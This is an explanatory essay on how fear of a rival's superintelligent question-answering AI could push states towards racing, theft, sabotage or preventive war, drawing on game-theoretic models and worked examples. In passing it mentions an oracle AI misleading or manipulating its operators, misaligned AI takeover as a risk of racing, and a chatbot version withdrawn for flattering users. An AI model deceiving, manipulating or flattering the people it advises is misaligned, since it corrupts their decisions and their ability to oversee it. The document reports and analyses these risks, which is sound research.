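# How the prospect of a rival's superintelligent advisor drives racing, theft, sabotage and preventive attack

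## What a superintelligent advisor is, and why rivals may react before it exists

A superintelligent advisor is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that only answers questions, but does so far better than the best human experts. It controls no robots, money or weapons, and people decide what to do with its answers. The older literature calls such a system an oracle, which *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions".

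Nobody has built a superintelligent advisor, but governments and companies are competing over the technology that might lead to one. Writers on strategy have begun to ask what a state would do if it thought a rival was about to succeed first. Most of them discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed people at those tasks. An advisor is a superintelligence whose only output is answers, so conclusions about superintelligence in general may only partly apply to it.

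A government could ask a superintelligent advisor where a rival's missile submarines are likely to be next week, given a year of sonar and satellite records, or how little it could concede and still keep a wavering ally in a treaty. An AI company could ask how to train a better system at a tenth of the present cost, and a good answer would widen whatever lead the company already had.

Researchers first became interested in oracles for safety reasons. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Grace (2014) summarised in *Superintelligence 15*, compared the oracle with a "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims on its own. An oracle looked easiest to contain because its builders could seal it off and let out only text. But Bostrom doubted that the three differed much in what they could ultimately bring about,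 because someone could ask an oracle for step-by-step instructions for anything a genie would do, or for the source code of a genie.

Restricting an advisor to answering questions thus limits how it can affect the world more than how much it can affect it. The restriction also does little to protect anyone other than its operators. Much of the early debate was about whether an oracle might mislead or manipulate those operators. A rival worries instead about the power the advisor would give whoever asks the questions, and has more reason to worry if the advisor works properly.

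### What a lead might be worth

Bostrom calls the largest possible prize a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a stricter test. The holder must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly have the political will to do it. By this test, even a very destructive weapon gives no decisive advantage if no government would be willing to use it.

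An example from Bostrom shows how a modest head start could become decisive. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from roughly human-level AI to a system that contributes more to its own improvement than all outside researchers together, and three more months to reach superintelligence. If a second project starts six months later, the leader has superintelligence in month 12, while the follower does not reach even the self-improvement point until month 15. Six months is a small gap by historical standards. Bostrom put the gap between the two Cold War superpowers at one to sixty months for six strategic technologies, including the fission bomb, the first satellite and the multiple-warhead missile.

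The example depends on how steeply progress accelerates. Pimpale expects large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, to take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, with several projects advancing at once and none far ahead. That would make a decisive advantage less likely but wouldn't rule one out, since Bostrom's example takes a full year.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, sorts AI's effects on states into three groups: deterrence and the projection of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand and adapt to its strategic surroundings. An advisor would directly help a state understand its surroundings, but it could add to the state's force or resources only through what people built or did with its answers.

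### Acting on a belief

Rivals can only respond to what they expect an unbuilt system to do, and those expectations can drive a race even if they are wrong. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by the American research institute RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to expectations that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

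Governments that take the threat of a rival's advisor seriously have a reason to act on forecasts. As a crude calculation, suppose a government sees one chance in ten that the advisor would end its independence. If it weighs outcomes by their probability, it should accept any effective countermeasure that would do it less than a tenth as much harm as losing its independence, and that could include drastic measures. This holds even if the true chance is zero, because the government is acting on its estimate. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because if the advisor does work, its owner may use the early answers to protect it against theft, sabotage or attack. The owner also can't easily make a binding promise today not to use its strength later, a difficulty known as the commitment problem.

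Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think disbelief may instead lower the risk of war. They think policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, though this complacency also leaves them unprepared for other dangers. They add that fear of a disarming first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

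Beliefs about superintelligence also differ between Beijing and Washington. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumes that China will monitor American projects closely and competently, so Beijing's beliefs about American superintelligence should stay fairly accurate. But it also notes that influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will scale to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, Beijing may become alarmed late and suddenly.

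*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, another RAND study, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that push states towards war over AGI. Reporting on a later version of the study, the newsletter Import AI observed that the odds of attack depend on what leaders believe about AI. Government advisers could therefore make war more likely by telling leaders how powerful AI may become, but withholding this has obvious problems too.

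Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that advisors might correct false beliefs. If every government had an advisor it trusted, and the advisors shared reliable methods for finding the truth, leaders would understand their strategic situation and could agree to avoid the worst outcomes. This argument depends on everyone having access, so it offers little reassurance about the period when only one side has an advisor and the other is suspicious.

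### Two reasons to expect less

Joel Brenner, a lawyer and former US counterintelligence chief, doubts that any machine can be the oracle strategists imagine. His first objection, in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026), concerns data. Secretive states such as North Korea are hard to spy on, and adversaries plant false information, which AI now helps them produce in greater quantities. Historical records can also mislead. American U-2 spy planes stayed away from Cuba for 38 days before the missile crisis of 1962. Lacking photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviets had placed no offensive missiles there, since Moscow had never done it before. A system trained only on history would tend to make the same error.

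Brenner's deeper objection is that the future is contingent, which more computing power would not change. A system in a given state can develop in several ways, and small errors in observing it grow, which is why long-range weather forecasts fail. Politics is even harder to forecast because a government that learns of a prediction about itself can change course. If both sides have capable advisors, each will be trying to forecast an opponent whose advisor is doing the same.

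This seems right about questions that depend on what particular people will choose to do, and it is a strong reason to doubt that an owner could foresee every move. It applies much less to requests for a weapon design or a cheaper way to train AI, where the owner can test the answer and no opponent can make it false by reacting. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, himself expects AI to enhance strategic planning and improve short-term political forecasting. An advisor that falls well short of an ancient oracle could still be much more valuable than a rival's best staff.

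The other sceptical argument is that even good answers may be of limited value to a state. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that building AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. The state would have to turn the capability into wealth, power and influence by applying it to specific valuable tasks at a competitive cost, and sometimes this could prove unworkable. Stokes describes several ways it might succeed, including economic growth, new military capabilities and influence over the information people see, but argues that each has limits.

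An advisor's intelligence should be even harder to convert into power, because every step depends on people. But how much this reassures a rival depends on what it believes about the owner's laboratories, factories and armed forces. A rival that already fears those institutions may think they lack only the advisor.

### Race, steal, sabotage or attack

A state that expects a rival to have an advisor soon can respond in four ways, and it need not choose only one.

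A state that fears a rival's superintelligent advisor can race by putting money, chips and researchers into its own system, hoping to get there first or, failing that, to keep the rival's lead too short to exploit. It can steal the rival's system or the research behind it, to reach parity without the full cost of development. It can sabotage the project, for example by launching a cyberattack on a data centre or secretly corrupting a training run, to delay it and perhaps leave doubt about who was responsible. Or it can attack openly, to end the project or break the rival's power before the rival can use the advisor's answers.

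Firms can race and steal, and an unscrupulous one might attempt sabotage, but only states can launch a military attack. The responses also reinforce one another. Sabotage gives the saboteur more time to race, and a thief can learn from a stolen system how far ahead the rival was. Bostrom expected a powerful state to try to acquire foreign projects by means ranging from bribery to conquest, and to consider destroying those it could not acquire, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. China and the United States, which lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over a seemingly harmless activity, but they allow that one might risk nuclear war, as Washington did over Cuba, to keep the other from gaining a decisive advantage.

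### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects its rival to be much stronger later, such as bombing a half-finished data centre for fear of what the finished one will do in three years. This differs from a preemptive attack, which a state makes because it believes its rival is about to attack, for example after seeing the rival fuel its missiles.

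Writers on AI often blur preemption and prevention. Pimpale writes that American hawks of the early Cold War advocated a "pre-emptive strike, or 'preventive war'" against the Soviet Union before it had a usable nuclear arsenal, as if the two terms meant the same thing. CNAS (2025) wrote of "military preemption" to ensure that no one can build AGI, which is prevention. The talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* warned that the prospect of a permanent advantage may increase the temptation of "preemptive war", but the motive there is also a future shift in power.

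The difference between preemption and prevention matters because it determines what might reassure the frightened side. Evidence that the rival plans no attack this month removes the reason for preemption but not the reason for prevention. With an advisor the fear would usually be preventive, since asking a machine questions doesn't look like preparing an attack, as fuelling a missile does. But preventive threats can also create a motive for preemption. If a government has been talking about bombing data centres, its rival has grounds to expect an attack and may consider striking first.

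### How an advisor differs from a weapon

A superintelligent advisor would differ from a weapon such as the atomic bomb in four ways that affect all of these choices. These differences are inferences from the definition and from how companies currently train AI, and there is no actual case to check them against.

Training an advisor would take large data centres and power supplies, which are hard to hide. Once training ends, the owner could perhaps answer its most important questions with a small fraction of that equipment, at another site. The project would therefore be most exposed to sabotage or attack before it was finished, which gives a fearful rival another reason to move early. But outsiders could see only the construction, not how capable the advisor was. CNAS warns that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, and the same would be true of the moment when an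 advisor became good enough to matter.

Using a superintelligent advisor would leave no public trace, unlike a missile test, which shows up on radar. Its owner could type a question and read the answer in a closed room. Rivals would have trouble telling whether the owner had asked for a vaccine or a war plan, so a promise to ask only for vaccines would be hard to check. They might also credit the advisor with successes it had nothing to do with, such as a run of shrewd diplomacy, and take them as proof that it works.

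An advisor could also be copied. A trained AI system consists of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the system on suitable hardware. Unlike stealing a warhead, stealing weights leaves the owner's original in place, so theft can let a rival catch up without disarming the owner. Copying also makes an attack less effective, because bombing the data centre achieves little if the owner keeps a second copy elsewhere.

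Finally, people would have to carry out the advice, which takes time. Engineers would have to test a missile defence design and factories would have to produce it in quantity, and a rival may notice the factories. This delay gives the rival a chance to catch up, bargain or strike before the advice changes the balance of power. Its length varies enormously with what the advisor is asked. A new weapon might take years, but knowing a flaw in the rival's codes or the lowest price its negotiators will accept could help the same day.

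## A formal model of the race: why fear of a rival's success lowers safety

Racing is likely to come before theft, sabotage or attack, because a government can start racing without breaking any law or admitting that it is afraid. The main danger is that a team in a hurry checks its work less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a short mathematical model of this trade-off between speed and safety.

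In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose one team has capability 0.9 and takes precautions of 0.6, while another has capability 0.7 and takes precautions of 0.3. The weaker team wins by 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%, compared with 40% if the stronger team had won.

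Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

### When everyone knows who is ahead

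Suppose that all capabilities are public and that the leader is ahead of the next team by d. The leader takes precautions s. To win, the follower has to make up the gap by being less careful, so its own safety must be just under s − d. Winning this way is worth s − d to the follower, because its success counts as 1 and a disaster as 0. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets s(1 − e). It is indifferent between the two when

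s − d = s(1 − e).

Subtracting s from both sides gives d = se, so s = d/e. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses s = d/e, or s = 1 if d/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues, who write the gap as Δ, get the same result. These choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

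With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. With the same lead, reducing enmity to 0.4 raises the safety level to 0.5, and at 0.2 the leader can take full precautions.

This leaves both teams worse off. At enmity 0.4, the leader's expected payoff is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.3. If the leader could take full precautions without being overtaken, it would get 1 and the follower would get 0.6. But the follower could then overtake it by taking precautions of just under 0.8, and would expect a payoff higher than 0.6. To reach the better outcome, the follower would have to promise not to take advantage of the leader's caution, and the leader would have to believe that promise.

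### Fear as a form of enmity

In the formula, "enmity" measures only how much a team loses when a rival succeeds. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, identify two reasons why it might be high, an existing rivalry and a large prize. They think the United States accepted risks in building the atomic bomb because it feared a German one, and would presumably have accepted fewer if Britain had been the competitor. When the prize is small, as with a new fighter jet, even bitter rivals are unlikely to take many risks to win, because losing would leave them only slightly worse off.

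A government's e therefore rises when it comes to believe that a rival's superintelligent advisor would let the rival dominate it, even if it likes the rival no less than before. If e rises from 0.4 to 1 in the example above, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise argue in *Against racing to AGI* that losing is much less frightening if AI gives no decisive strategic advantage, because the losers may still catch up. Mistaken fear also raises e. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one.

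The paper gives all teams the same enmity, but the e in d/e comes from the follower's calculation. So if the two teams differ in enmity, the follower's fear determines how careful the leader can be. A leader with little fear of its rival would still have to cut corners on safety if the rival was terrified of it. The leader could therefore make itself safer by reassuring the follower, and it might try to do this by offering to share the technology.

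The model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, which fits some kinds of AI better than others. An advisor can do harm only through its answers, and bad advice might mostly hurt the owner who acted on it. A follower who expected this would be more willing to let the leader go first. In the same calculation, with a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to about 0.33 if the follower values the leader's disaster at 0.2 instead of 0. This is an inference from the model, and it fails in the worst cases, such as when an owner asks for a cure and releases a dangerous virus by following the instructions.

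### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues compare the public case with two others, drawing each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

In the first of these cases, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The authors thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard the problem was. A team that slightly reduces its precautions becomes slightly more likely to win, and winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win. But it also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

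In the other case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not the other teams'. Then s = x/(en − e + 1), up to the same maximum, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
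| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Public knowledge is often the most dangerous condition because the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close, even if both are very capable. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance of a close finish. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is moderate and skill matters little, as the third row shows.

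Adding teams raises the risk if capabilities are either public or completely unknown. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk when μ is high, because the winner among many teams is less likely to be weak. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues don't take this as a reason to split teams up, and they generally favour mergers.

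It is unclear how a government could use the finding about ignorance, since companies advertise their results and states spy on each other. The authors also concede that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that openness always makes a race safer.

### Adding luck

The model makes one very strong assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins. If two teams with full enmity are only 0.01 apart, the leader's safety is 0.01 and disaster is almost certain. Actual research involves luck, so a team that drops its precautions might still lose.

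Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the model but limit it to two states and add a measure of "decisiveness", m, which sets how reliably the state with the higher score wins. The leader's odds of winning are exp(m × its lead in score). A lead of 0.1 gives it a 62% chance of winning if m is 5 and over 99% if m is 50. As m rises without limit, luck no longer affects the outcome and the leader's safety in the public case is again d/e.

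Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety greatly improves the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether public or private knowledge is riskier. In one simulation with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was riskier when decisiveness (m) was above about 6, and safer when it was below. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners gains close rivals less, so they become careful again, and they do so sooner if they can see each other.

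The development of the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can grow during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how far extra effort would get them, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had much better estimates and could forecast roughly how long the work would take. Secrecy and spending increased, and the Trinity test went ahead although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a fission explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

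Two Cold War races fit the predictions about information. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles in the late 1950s, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rushing its own programme. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. Reliable public information might have prevented this race. In the satellite race the two sides really were close, and the very public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made the United States hurry. It launched its own satellite four months later.

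These cases illustrate the model but do not really test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also count South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a close race that stayed calm because of secrecy, which is hard to justify because South Africa was far behind both superpowers. The missile example concerns a buildup of weapons, while the model is about accidents during development.

In the original model, only the winner's precautions matter. They also consider a version in which the loser runs risky tests too. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both become less careful. This version seems more realistic for AI, because companies already test and release powerful systems without waiting to see who comes first.

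*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a related model of which side will use a risky technology. A state that is behind and only moderately hostile doesn't use it unless it catches up with the leader, but a very hostile state that is close behind may use it early in the hope of getting ahead.

### When holding back becomes stable

The teams in these models are already racing and decide only how careful to be. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would choose not to speed up at all.

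Each country chooses a baseline or accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates develops AGI with probability x, which is below one half.

If both countries keep to the baseline, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c, so it gains by accelerating if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is greater, they are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual acceleration, because once a rival has accelerated,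 both countries bear the danger anyway and holding back only makes losing more likely.

Fear of a rival's advisor can move countries from one game to the other. Let A be 100, B be 60, x be 0.3 and c be 12. Accelerating alone improves a country's prospects by 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than c, so restraint can hold. Now suppose both governments decide that coming second would mean living under the winner's control, so B drops to 10. The gain rises to 0.2 × 90 = 18, which exceeds c, and restraint collapses even though the technology is no more dangerous than before. The gap between A and B plays much the same role here as enmity does in the older model.

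Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round, with a probability p that nobody reaches AGI in that round. Meanwhile they collect returns from ordinary AI progress. If each country has to stick to one strategy, restraint is stable only when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F,

where C is what a country earns per round when both hold back and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. In the fearful example, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint must pay about 0.67 more than accelerating. At a 50% chance it must pay 6 more. So restraint becomes harder to keep up as AGI appears to get closer.

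In the short run, a country probably does better by accelerating alone than by holding back alongside its rival. Mutual restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can react to each other. For example, both might hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. When AGI seems far enough away, this works as long as both do better per round under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration. But each country must be able to detect the other's cheating, and a country that cheats and wins in the same round is never punished. An advisor makes both problems worse if its owner can improve and use it in secret.

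The report also assumes that both governments have the same information and judge the risks and rewards alike. This is a large simplification, because Washington and Beijing may disagree about how close superintelligence is. The report lists differing perceptions as something future work should add.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. In Root's model, the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but their dominant equilibrium is to sabotage each other. The competition gets worse when the model adds repeated rounds, the option of a preemptive strike, or "wonder weapons" that depend on an AGI breakthrough. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or the spread of the technology.

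Repetition can support restraint in the first of the two RAND papers but adds to instability in the second. A plausible reason is that Root's players can damage each other, so more rounds give them more opportunities to do so. In both papers, cooperation becomes possible when the players share risks that are large enough and that winning would not remove.

Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the first RAND model, this holds only if c is large and both governments believe it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think c is large because the risks of racing include takeover by misaligned AI and preventive war. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but reply that this certainty is implausible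 and that a country's own choice affects what its opponent does. That is a good reason to try restraint first, though it is less helpful to a government that believes its opponent is already racing in secret.

### Would a faster race be safer?

All these models assume that countries gain speed by giving up safety, but Sarah Kreps argues that going faster could reduce the danger. Her essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

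Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. States can't tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend, so they assume the worst and may attack because they fear being weaker later. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten the dangerous period before AGI if governments and leading companies could follow each other's progress through published test results and how much computing power each uses.

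She also expects AGI itself to help once it exists, as something close to a superintelligent advisor. It would forecast how a blockade or sanctions might play out and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. Governments and companies would run their own versions and test them with shared methods, so that rivals would at least have similar expectations about where a crisis was heading.

In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that the speed of the competition is itself the problem, and cites what companies already do. Outside testers used to have months with some new models, and now often get days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their published safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do, which is very nearly the follower's threat and the leader's response from the 2013 model. OpenAI also had to withdraw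 a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users. That fault could do a lot of damage in a system whose only job is to advise a head of government.

Brundage does not think shorter timelines would make war less likely. He expects governments to have only weeks or months to react to changes that took years in the Cold War, and a state that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to become useless may feel it has to strike first. He wants common safety standards, ways to verify them and incentives to comply.

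One way to compare the two positions is to calculate the total risk. Ten years with a 5% chance of catastrophe each year give a total risk of about 40%, and five years at 10% give about 41%. So halving the dangerous period helps only if the yearly risk less than doubles. Kreps gives reasons to want a shorter period but no evidence that the yearly risk would stay low in a faster race, while Brundage has some evidence that competition is already making companies less careful. Brundage has the better case on this point, though his examples are commercial and involve much weaker systems than those that worry both writers.

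Transparency is the stronger part of Kreps's proposal, and it doesn't depend on speed. A state that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble, and a state that wrongly thought it was behind can stop panicking. But Kreps acknowledges that a country that opens up while its rival stays secret may be at a disadvantage. And if Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, showing two close rivals exactly how close they are can make a decisive race more dangerous. AI may well be such a race if Brundage is correct that progress comes mostly from applying more computing power and data to a known method.

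Her argument also depends on the period of uncertainty eventually ending. The arrival of an advisor might not end it, because outsiders still could not judge how capable the advisor was. Published test results would help only if the rival believed they described the owner's best system.

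## Why an expected shift in power can lead to attack now

A state that expects to lose the race may consider attacking, but fear alone doesn't explain why it would fight, because war destroys things both sides want. If two governments can roughly foresee how a war would end, they could agree to that outcome at the start and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that, under very broad conditions, both sides would prefer some settlement to war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 10, each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 0.5 from the fighting, whoever wins. Each expects 4.5 from war, so both would do better to split it equally and get 5.

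Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational governments might still fight. The first is that they may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, and so disagree about what a war would bring. An advisor could make this disagreement worse, and both sides might then expect to win. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

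The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when the two governments agree about everything and neither is greedy or mistaken. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers a state that is weak now but will soon be strong. To avoid an attack today, it must promise its temporarily stronger rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting. Once it is stronger, it will want to break that promise, and it certainly will if the shift in power is large and fast enough. The rival foresees this and fights while it is still stronger.

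Powell argues that disputes over things nobody can divide are also commitment problems. A decisive strategic advantage is one such thing, because two rivals can't both have it. They could draw lots for it, with each side's odds matching its chance of winning a war, and avoid the destruction of fighting. But the loser would have no reason to respect the result.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, two states share a stream of benefits, such as trade, territory and influence, worth 1 unit in each of ten periods. One state fears that the other is about to finish a superintelligent advisor. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stream from then on, and war damage would take 0.5 units from the fearful state whether it wins or loses. The fearful state's chance of winning is 50% today but will fall to 10% after the first period if the advisor works.

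If the fearful state fights now, it expects half of the 10 units minus the cost of the war, which is 4.5.

If the fearful state waits, the rival might give it everything at stake in the first period, worth 1, to keep the peace. With nine periods left, the fearful state could expect only 0.1 × 9 − 0.5 = 0.4 from a later war, so the rival has no reason to offer it more than that. Waiting therefore yields at most 1.4, less than a third of what fighting now yields.

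The rival would willingly give up more than this to avoid a war. If it gave up the first period and another 3.5 units over the remaining nine, the fearful state would have its 4.5 and the rival would keep 5.5, which is more than it could expect from fighting. But once the advisor works, the rival can take back 3.1 of those 3.5 units, and the fearful state cannot stop it. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help states make binding commitments. An advisor might well suggest good ways to do this, but the suggestions would come from the same system that makes the commitment necessary, and probably too late.

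Nobody can be sure that an unbuilt advisor will work. If it fails, the fearful state keeps its 50% chance of winning and can insist on 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 = 4 units in the later periods. If r is the probability that the advisor works, waiting yields up to

1 + 0.4r + 4(1 − r) = 5 − 3.6r.

This is less than 4.5 once r exceeds about 14%, so a one-in-six chance that the advisor works would be enough to justify an attack.

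The threshold rises with the cost of war:

| Cost of war to the fearful state | Attack pays if the chance that the advisor works is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 or more | never |

If the losses from war are 6, as they might be in a nuclear war, fighting is worth −1 to the fearful state, and it would do better to give up everything without resisting.

The speed of the shift matters too. Suppose war costs 0.5 again, but the chance of winning falls to 10% over five periods, passing through 45%, 39%, 31% and 20%. At each step, the fearful state loses less than the 1 unit that the rival can hand over in that period, so the rival's concessions can prevent war throughout the decline. New weapon designs might cause a gradual decline like this, but a way to break the other side's codes would not.

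The example also assumes that the rival will exploit any advantage it gets. If the advisor has a 40% chance of working but there is only a 30% chance that its owner would exploit it, the overall danger is 12% and attacking is no longer worthwhile. The owner can therefore benefit from costly signals, which are sacrifices that make a statement of intent more believable.

*War as a Commitment Problem* describes how states can also fight without a sudden shift in power, if they expect deterring an attack to cost more than a war to eliminate the threat. A government that expected to spend heavily for decades on countermeasures to its rival's advisor might decide that one war would cost less.

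### Attacking on suspicion

Unlike in the example, a rival would have to choose to build the advisor, and might do so in secret. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, discusses a paper by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments, such as a nuclear programme. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of attack deters it and peace holds. But a state that can hide the investment may be tempted to finish the weapon and present it as an accomplished fact. Its adversary knows this and may attack without proof that the weapon is being built.

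Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, where the United States found no active nuclear weapons programme. They also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't building a weapon. The threat of an effective war deters most states that might otherwise build one, so a larger share of the states still under suspicion are innocent.

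In the worked example, if a government attacked whenever it saw a 14% chance of a working advisor, about six in seven of its attacks would be on projects that would not have produced one. AI projects would also be much harder to judge than nuclear ones, because the same data centre could train a customer service system or an advisor.

MAIM is a proposal that rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay critical of MAIM, objects that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. This uncertainty should make cautious leaders hold back, but it might lead anxious leaders to attack early, since they couldn't count on recognising the last moment at which an attack would still work.

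### What would make an attack likely

Burdette and Demelash identify four variables in the RAND study of preventive attack that determine how strong the temptation to attack is, including the expected shift in power. According to Import AI, they think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and to last for whoever develops it first. An attack is less likely if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because states that are behind then expect to have time to catch up.

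The decision to attack also depends on how well an attack is likely to work. If AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, a rival could hope to stop its development by destroying them, but would have much less hope if the developer had spread the work over many protected sites.

The remaining variables are the harm that attacking could bring on the attacker, including through a wider war, and whether leaders believe conflict with the rival is inevitable. They might expect the rival to invade, or to make intolerable demands once it is strong enough. An advisor that controls no weapons could still help its owner make such demands.

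Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. To attack, leaders would have to believe that AGI would shift power decisively and irreversibly, that this would leave them defenseless against a committed enemy, and that force could prevent it without starting an equally bad general war. The last belief is especially hard to hold about a country with a large nuclear arsenal.

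The study also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly of its own, and the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this finding. So the main danger may come from the state that has the first advisor, even though its rival has more to fear.

The worked example suggests one reason. Suppose the owner has a 90% chance of winning a war while it has the only advisor, and expects this to drop to 50% after one period, when the rival finishes its own. With nine periods left, fighting at once is worth 8.1 units minus the damage the owner suffers in the war. If it waits, it gets at most 1 unit for the current period, plus whatever it could secure by fighting for the other eight with a 50% chance of winning. The owner does better by attacking if the damage is less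 than 7.1 units, whereas the fearful state in the original example would not fight if the damage were 4 or more. A stronger state can also expect to suffer less damage in a war.

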